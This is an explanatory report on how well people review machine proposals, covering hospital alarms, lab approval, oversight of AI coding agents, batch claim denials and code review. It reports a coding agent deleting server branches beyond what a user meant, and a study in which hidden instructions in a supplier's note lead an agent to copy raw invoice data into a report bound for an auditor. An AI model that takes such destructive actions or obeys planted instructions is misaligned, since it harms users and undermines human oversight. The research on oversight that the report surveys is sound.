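- An alarm for a lethal heart rhythm brought them in 1.2 minutes, and other alarms in 10.4.

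Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in this study needed action, or 0.4%, about the same as the share of flawed plates at Ginkgo. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses answered those 50 in under a minute on average, and takes this as a sign that they were good at predicting which alarms would matter. Some of the speed may be because the sickest children tend to have a nurse close by. The summary also reports that nurses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, so tiredness may have had some effect despite the null result for needless alarms.

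Emergency staff in Sweden made a similar distinction. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments. Staff acknowledged high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. In the busier departments, alarms sounded 120 times an hour. By the study's estimates, doubling that rate would slow the response to a high-severity alarm by about one second and to a low-severity alarm by about 25. Staff can acknowledge an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times may make them look more responsive than they were.

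Both studies suggest that people can ration their attention well when they have useful cues about where to direct it. Without such cues, staff may give up on the alarms altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of newer ward monitoring, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerting, and in some of them staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

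### What happened when hospitals cut the volume

Hospitals can remove many alarms fairly easily. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have avoided most of the alarms, but it would also sound 30 seconds late in a real emergency.

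It is harder to find out whether people respond better to the remaining alerts, because removing useless ones improves the averages even if nobody's behaviour changes. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70, now out of 500, and their override rate would fall to 86%.

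The same problem affects *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a before-and-after study of intensive-care nurses. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the number of alarms fell from 694 to 522, the false share fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, and effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% of all alarms. But effective responses would have risen by almost exactly as much if the nurses had responded effectively to 60% of true alarms and 34% of false ones both before and after receiving the manual.

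A children's hospital made a much deeper cut in alarm notifications, which Pater, Sosa and colleagues described in 2020. According to a summary by Philips, which sells patient monitors, initial notifications fell by more than two thirds, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day (*Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications*, 2026). Nurses were more satisfied, and calls to the emergency team and transfers to intensive care did not change. The cut caused no apparent harm, but the steady outcomes are not evidence that nurses caught more emergencies. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a smaller project that was less successful.

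*The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) describes how the Leuven hospital corrected the rule behind its blood-thinner alerts by replacing the fixed 14-day window with one suited to each of the most common or important interactions. Alerts fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per 100 prescriptions, about 200 fewer a day, and the software still caught the interactions it should. The study measured the number of alerts, so it is unknown whether doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

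The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, which Bakker, Klopotowska, Dongelmans and colleagues (2024) reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units switched one after another, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The researchers counted the dangerous combinations that patients received, a number that does not fall automatically when useless alerts are removed. Among 9,887 patients, these combinations fell by 12% after adjustment, as *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports. Staff also properly monitored more of the remaining combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

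However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the 12% may be the benefit of introducing alerts in the other four. The trial is good evidence for using a short list of serious warnings, but weaker evidence that cutting a long list makes people pay more attention to the warnings that remain.

### Repeated and irrelevant questions in the laboratory

Hospital override rates don't apply to laboratories, because a reviewer who approves an experiment is accepting the machine's suggestion rather than overriding it. The findings on relevance and repetition are more likely to apply, particularly to warnings that laboratory software attaches to its own proposals.

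If validation software puts the same caution about a solvent on 400 of 480 plates, the reviewer will decide how to handle it after the first few and dismiss the rest, much as the New York clinicians dismissed repeated drug alerts. The laboratory would do better to agree on a maximum concentration when it approves the campaign and have the software warn the reviewer only when a plate exceeds it. Campaign review would help in this way even if nobody were tired, because it settles recurring questions once and leaves only warnings about something new.

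Silencing a repeated warning completely would be a mistake. The 88 dangerous blood-thinner orders in Leuven triggered the same alert as thousands of harmless ones, and nobody could have told the dangerous orders from the harmless ones by the alert's wording. The hospital needed a better rule, much as the team at Ginkgo needed the volume check it added after the overfilled plate.

The evidence that raw numbers matter little is limited in scope. Five thousand prompts a year is about 20 per working day, and the New York clinicians moved to a different patient after each small group of prompts. Like the Swedish telephone records, these figures are a poor guide to how someone would approve 2,000 similar proposals in a day. Nurses used the type of alarm and what they knew about the child to help find the 0.4% of alarms that mattered, but reviewers of unflagged proposals lack such cues.

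To check its reviewers, a laboratory could borrow the Leuven pharmacists' method and have a second chemist reread a random sample of approved proposals and count how many should have been rejected. In Leuven, pharmacists recommended a change about once in every 32 overrides they reviewed. If only one approval in 240 were faulty, as at Ginkgo, the chemist would have to reread about 2,400 to find ten mistakes, and many of those experiments would already have run. The pharmacists could often still stop a drug after the doctor ordered it, which is another reason for a delay between approval and the run.

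## People approving the actions of AI agents

A programmer who lets an AI agent run a command is accepting a machine's proposal, as a laboratory reviewer does when approving an experiment, unlike a doctor who overrides a drug warning. The programmer also sees routine and risky requests together, usually with nothing to mark the risky ones, and may answer dozens or hundreds in a day. This is the closest situation researchers have measured to approving large numbers of machine-proposed experiments.

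Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The agent's mistakes can do damage. At Anthropic, for example, a user told it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and it started deleting branches on the server.

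The agent can also ask the user to approve a plan for a whole task. Approving a command is like approving one experiment, while approving a plan is like campaign review, although a plan covers one programming task rather than months of experiments.

### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic was about to replace most of these permission requests with an automated checker and wanted to know how well people did the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tested this. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the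 tester approved it.

143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through.

This is the most direct evidence so far that people get worse at approving proposals as the number grows. But even early on, five in six testers missed the command. If all the testers had matched the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses. In Turan's fatigue model, a reviewer starts out perfect and falls to 20%, but these testers started below 20%. On these figures, a laboratory that eliminated fatigue and changed nothing else would still miss most faults.

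Some of the decline may also have a cause other than fatigue. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Hasty testers would get through 50 requests sooner, so the late group may have included more of them.

There are several reasons to expect a laboratory reviewer to do better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no stake in the project, so a disaster would not have harmed them. Each tester also met only one planted fault, so the experiment didn't test whether people become more careful after catching one, or after learning that they missed one. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and poor human performance helped its case.

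The company did not publish how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they were reviewing poorly or just rubber-stamping. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the same share that Claude Code's users refuse across all permission requests, their approval rates for safe and dangerous commands would have differed by 14 percentage points early in a session and by 2 points after 50 requests. By then, whether a command was dangerous would have had little effect on their decisions.

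People with their own projects at stake also let harmful actions through. Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users were not randomly assigned to a method, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions people stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

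In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

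Three quarters of those surveyed said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but a programmer, unlike a nurse hearing an alarm, has to read the command to find out that it deletes something.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. One could take it as strong evidence for campaign review, since people seem to engage with a proposal when it is worth reading.

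The two rates don't establish that. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users may reject a harmless plan because it adds a feature they don't want or uses a library they dislike. Nobody measured how many faulty plans users approved, so the share of faulty plans they caught is unknown.

A plan also contains more to object to than a command does. Suppose a plan leads to 16 actions, and the user would object to each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance of objecting to at least one is

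1 − 0.97^16 = 39%.

A user who rejected plans on that basis would produce both of Anthropic's figures without examining plans any more closely than commands. This is only an illustration, because real plans vary in length and objections to different steps are hardly independent. But the difference between 3% and 39% could come largely from plans being larger than commands.

Plans give people a better way to object to an overall approach than individual commands do. Someone who refuses a command may be rejecting only that action or the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish the two. Laboratory reviewers face the same difficulty. If a chemist rejects an experiment because the campaign is testing the wrong hypothesis, the software may propose a similar experiment next.

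Many users have stopped answering individual requests. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. These users now approve work in larger units, but without the deliberate review that campaign review requires. They don't have to state an aim or a stopping rule before such a permission takes effect.

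### Approving less and interrupting more

Users who stop approving each action may still be monitoring the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

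Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action can refuse one before it starts, so they have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong.

That is plausible, because if people had stopped supervising, interruptions should have fallen as automatic approval rose. But the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how well people supervise. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or make a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. The analysis also compares different people, and those who stay for 750 sessions probably trusted the agent more from the start.

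So supervision changed form, but nobody knows whether it became weaker. One worrying sign is that, in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Interrupting also suits software better than chemistry. A programmer who notices a bad edit a minute later can often restore the earlier version of the file, but a chemist can only stop the robots before the next plate, not reverse a reaction. Interrupting works only if someone is watching at the right time, which is unlikely when an agent works for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher, as the one in Toronto did.

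### Experiments that compare plans, rules and single steps

Usage records can't show which form of approval catches more, because users choose the form themselves. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared plan review with step approval in an experiment where 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

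| What people could review | Correct results, all six tasks | Currency task (fault in the plan) | Trip task (fault in a step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| Each step | 53% | 0% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 3% |
| The plan and each step | 56% | 13% | 22% |

Neither form of review clearly improved results overall, but the two tasks in the last columns show how they differ. The plan for the currency task put two trades into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so one trade never happened. Only people who could edit the plan got the task right. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help, while approving each step raised the success rate from about 5% to over 20%.

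Laboratories should expect the same division between faults in a campaign's design and faults in carrying it out. But in He and colleagues' experiment, most people failed to correct either fault even when they reviewed at the right level.

One reason is that they believed the plans. Three of the six plans were flawed, and among people who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% said they trusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes slightly improved the flawed currency plan but made all three good plans worse on average. People can therefore object to plans at a high rate, as they do in Claude Code, and still be poor at detecting flaws. The participants were crowd workers handling somebody else's errands, and the plans had to follow unfamiliar formatting rules, so experts reviewing their own campaign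 might do much better.

#### Setting rules in advance

Another way to approve many actions at once is to set limits beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

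One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. Before the day began, the third group set one rule each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Those who saw only the actions the AI model referred to them blocked 53.9%, and those who set rules blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rate for people who set rules was 20 percentage points lower than for those who decided on every action (confidence interval 8 to 32).

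Most of these failures came from approvals people gave during the day, not from their rules, so the result is weaker evidence against campaign review than it seems. People had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at the time. Firm rules blocked 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they applied to (67%), while people blocked 66 of the 199 they were asked about (33%). The comparison is not a fair test, because people who choose "never" are probably more cautious to begin with. But it suggests that a laboratory gains little from campaign limits if every limit ends in "ask the reviewer". In Toronto, by contrast, software could refuse a measurement outside the approved terms.

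Seven of the ten actions that Yan's second group saw were unrequested, yet the group approved 46% of these faulty actions. This is a warning for laboratories that hope to have software pick out doubtful proposals for review. The approval requests described each action neutrally and didn't say why it had been referred. A laboratory could try including the reason.

Yan counted some harmless actions as overreach. In every group, more than 80% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. A day of 18 actions was too short to exhaust anyone, so Yan tested individual approval under favourable conditions. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

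#### Faults that no single step reveals

A reviewer can also approve a series of harmless-looking steps that together do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

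Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some of these violations were visible in the request itself, and others depended on earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
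| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 percentage points with the first display to 62 with the last, so people got better at telling the requests apart rather than just refusing more of them. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, first the exact details of the action and then the instructions and the history. The summary may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate of its effect ranged from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. The summary made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary.

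This suggests an option between approving experiments one by one and approving a whole campaign. A laboratory could keep individual approval but show reviewers each experiment beside the campaign's limits and running totals, such as how much of an irreplaceable sample is left. If the times in this study hold elsewhere, each decision would take about twice as long. The extra time would be trivial for Ginkgo's 480 plates but more than 150 hours for 36,000 recipes.

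Volunteers with the shortest description still stopped 45% of forbidden requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests in this study were bad, and the volunteers had nothing to do except judge them. Anthropic's testers faced one bad request while trying to finish a coding job, which is closer to how a busy researcher would approve experiments.

People could also give approval at a few points during the work. Salerno and colleagues mention a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints inside a task to a single confirmation at the end. This preference suggests that people would accept checkpoints, but it isn't evidence that checkpoints catch more faults. In a laboratory, the natural place for a checkpoint is between rounds, after the latest results are in and before the robots start the next plates.

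### Active and confident, but still wrong

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that opening files, running calculations and feeling sure of a decision are weak signs that a laboratory's reviewers are checking effectively. In the experiment, 36 people who knew Python worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but still passed the tests provided, which the participants knew covered only basic functions.

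They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They had not been idle in the other cases. In 65 of the 71, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but the number shrank at each later stage:

- In 40 cases, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge exposed the defect. To find it, someone had to spot it in the code, or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. The overfilled plate at Ginkgo was similar, in that a reviewer could have studied the ingredients at length without adding up the volumes.

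Confidence ratings were little help in identifying the failures. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 where they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so requiring a minimum reading time would not necessarily produce the same benefit.

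Skill in the subject seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. A laboratory would therefore do better to choose a reviewer who knows the chemistry than one who has approved thousands of proposals.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop could be much smaller. If the drop is real, long runs of good proposals would quickly undo the effect of an occasional obvious failure.

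#### When the process looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people checking those attempts noticed.

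The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time if they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time if they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks' difficulty may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which supports the idea that the display mattered too.

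For the third study, the researchers combined the list with a detailed record of the agent's steps and compared it with the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study had only 12 participants, too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but if real, it would be a serious drawback in a laboratory, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

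A campaign plan is also a description of a process, and flawed campaigns can look reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are a reason to have the reviewer examine a list of the plan's assumptions as well as its steps. For the protein experiments, that list might include the concentration of each stock solution and the units in GPT-5's calculations. Someone would have to make sure the list was complete, though. Grunde-McLaughlin's team prepared its lists by hand, but laboratory software would have to identify its own assumptions, including those nobody had thought to question.

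## What happens to scrutiny when decisions are reviewed in batches

The simplest way to spare a reviewer thousands of approvals is to let one signature cover many proposals. The reviewer could still read every proposal, but signing for 50 takes no longer than signing for one, whether or not anyone has read them.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims in batches. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim before the doctor reviews it, and this process can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Refusing a cheap test could cost more than paying for it, so Cigna paid many such claims without reading them.

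Cigna brought in Alan Muney to find savings, and his team listed the tests and treatments that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with this list, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", and picked out those that didn't match. Cigna's medical directors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said the directors would "click and submit", and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

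Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors signed most of the denials, and one of them signed 121,000. At five minutes per claim, those 121,000 would have taken one person about five years of full-time work.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

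One case can't show how often the denials were wrong, and appeals are a poor guide because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals are also an incomplete guide to a different kind of decision, refusals to approve treatment in advance. According to a congressional committee's letter that ProPublica also reported, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five of these refusals, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. So about 16 in every 100 refusals were overturned on appeal, but the figures don't show how many of the 80 that patients accepted were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% success rate is unlikely to hold for the refusals that weren't appealed.

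Cigna did deliberate over the list itself. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, but warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. This was much like a campaign review, because one considered decision settled thousands of later ones and the doctors' signatures added little. But to protect patients, reviewers would also have had to ask who might need the test despite having the wrong diagnosis code.

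Cigna's doctors also had reason to hurry, because they received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day found that nurses had entered the wrong name, body part or disease in patients' files. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day said her bosses told her to work faster. She reviewed individual files, not PxDx batches, but her account shows the kind of mistake a doctor can catch only by opening the file.

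#### Cigna's defence

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was created to pay routine claims faster, that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that patients had already received the care in question. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said the procedures involved were few and relatively cheap. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

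Cigna's lawyers gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that summarised both sides' positions. They said the medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate.

This defence is plausible when, for example, a policy covers a test for only ten diagnoses. Every claim in a batch may then fail for the same reason, and a doctor who understands the policy may learn nothing more from each file. But the defence works only if a diagnosis code captures everything that matters about a patient. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

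#### The lawsuit

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors approved the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's wording could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

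At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that such a ruling does not decide the merits. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It also dismissed the other claims of three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their cases.

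By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29, 2026 to represent all affected policyholders, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, but in late 2026 the courts are not close to deciding whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

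### Larger changes and more changes

Programmers also choose how much to give a reviewer at once. They group their edits into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. The usual advice is to keep each change below 200 to 400 lines. It comes from a 2006 study by SmartBear, which sells code-review software, of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes.

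That study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the share they missed is unknown. Larger changes may contain more routine code, with fewer defects per line. The number of defects found per line also falls if reviewers don't comment more on larger changes. A reviewer who makes two comments on every change makes 20 per 1,000 lines when the change has 100 lines, and two per 1,000 when it has 1,000. That reviewer may be skimming the larger change, or may have found everything wrong with it.

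A much larger and more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. When developers started using AI, their pull requests became over a third larger on average, but the number of review comments on each rose only slightly. This suggests fewer comments per line, as in the Cisco study. But after June 2025, size and comments both rose by a third or more across the company, whether or not a developer had started using AI, so larger pull requests did not always get thinner reviews.

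Their median change grew from 35 lines to 61, still far below the traditional 200-line threshold for trouble. The reviewers struggled mainly with the number of changes.

#### What reviewers did when output doubled

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total output grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

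The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in output gives a rough estimate of how many changes people reviewed, and how many they commented on, for every 1,000 changes the company had previously produced.

| What people did with a change | Before | April 2026 |
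|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 390 | 650 |
| Approved it without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not review it | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The number of changes that received comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed capacity for careful work than like fatigue, which should have reduced the number of reviews with comments. Reviewers seem to have done about as much close reading as before and handled the rest more quickly.

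Reviewers had twice as many changes to read, so they probably didn't read all of them as closely as before. A silent approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, though, because a sound change may need no comment, and comments would also have become rarer if the changes had improved.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined code review in the public projects of 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most evidence of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. That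 group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so automation explains at most part of the low rate.

#### Why a steady share of reverts is only partly reassuring

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of all changes. Perhaps the reviews that people stopped doing had caught very little. Automated reviews may also have replaced them, since the share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

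Reverts are an incomplete measure, however. Programmers revert a change if its fault shows up and undoing it is easier than repairing it, so reverts don't capture unnoticed faults or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The share of changes reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it had been earlier, but the share fell because the number of changes had risen by a factor of 1.8.

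Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were using AI to clear old defects or repairing new code that AI had written, because they had no record of what each fix addressed. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but this check would miss repairs by colleagues and defects that took longer to surface.

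The laboratory equivalent of a revert is a plate that someone has to repeat. A laboratory that counted only repeated plates would notice when a plate made no protein, but not when a plate ran perfectly and still could not answer the experiment's question.

### When the law treats a review as real

The California court judged Cigna's process against the wording of particular health plans and a state law that allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation sets a more general test, restricting decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to escape this restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

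Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement in a decision counts only if it is meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

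By this test, a Cigna medical director has the competence, and presumably the authority, to pay a claim. It is doubtful whether the director considers all the relevant data or has any real influence on the result. A laboratory reviewer could fail in the same way. An experienced chemist who can stop any plate lacks the information to judge it if they see only its name and an approve button.

Reviewers can still miss mistakes when these conditions are met. The physicians who received flawed ChatGPT advice in the 2025 trial had the necessary competence and authority and could see the complete case, but the advice still misled them.

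Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses that problem by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest goal, since those physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

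This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed it to December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty will never apply to many AI-guided laboratories, because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The data protection rules concern decisions about people, so they do not cover the choice of a chemical experiment either. Laboratories can adopt these tests but will mostly have to enforce them themselves.

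### Whether a required signature can do harm

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The requirement gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of those who chose the algorithm.

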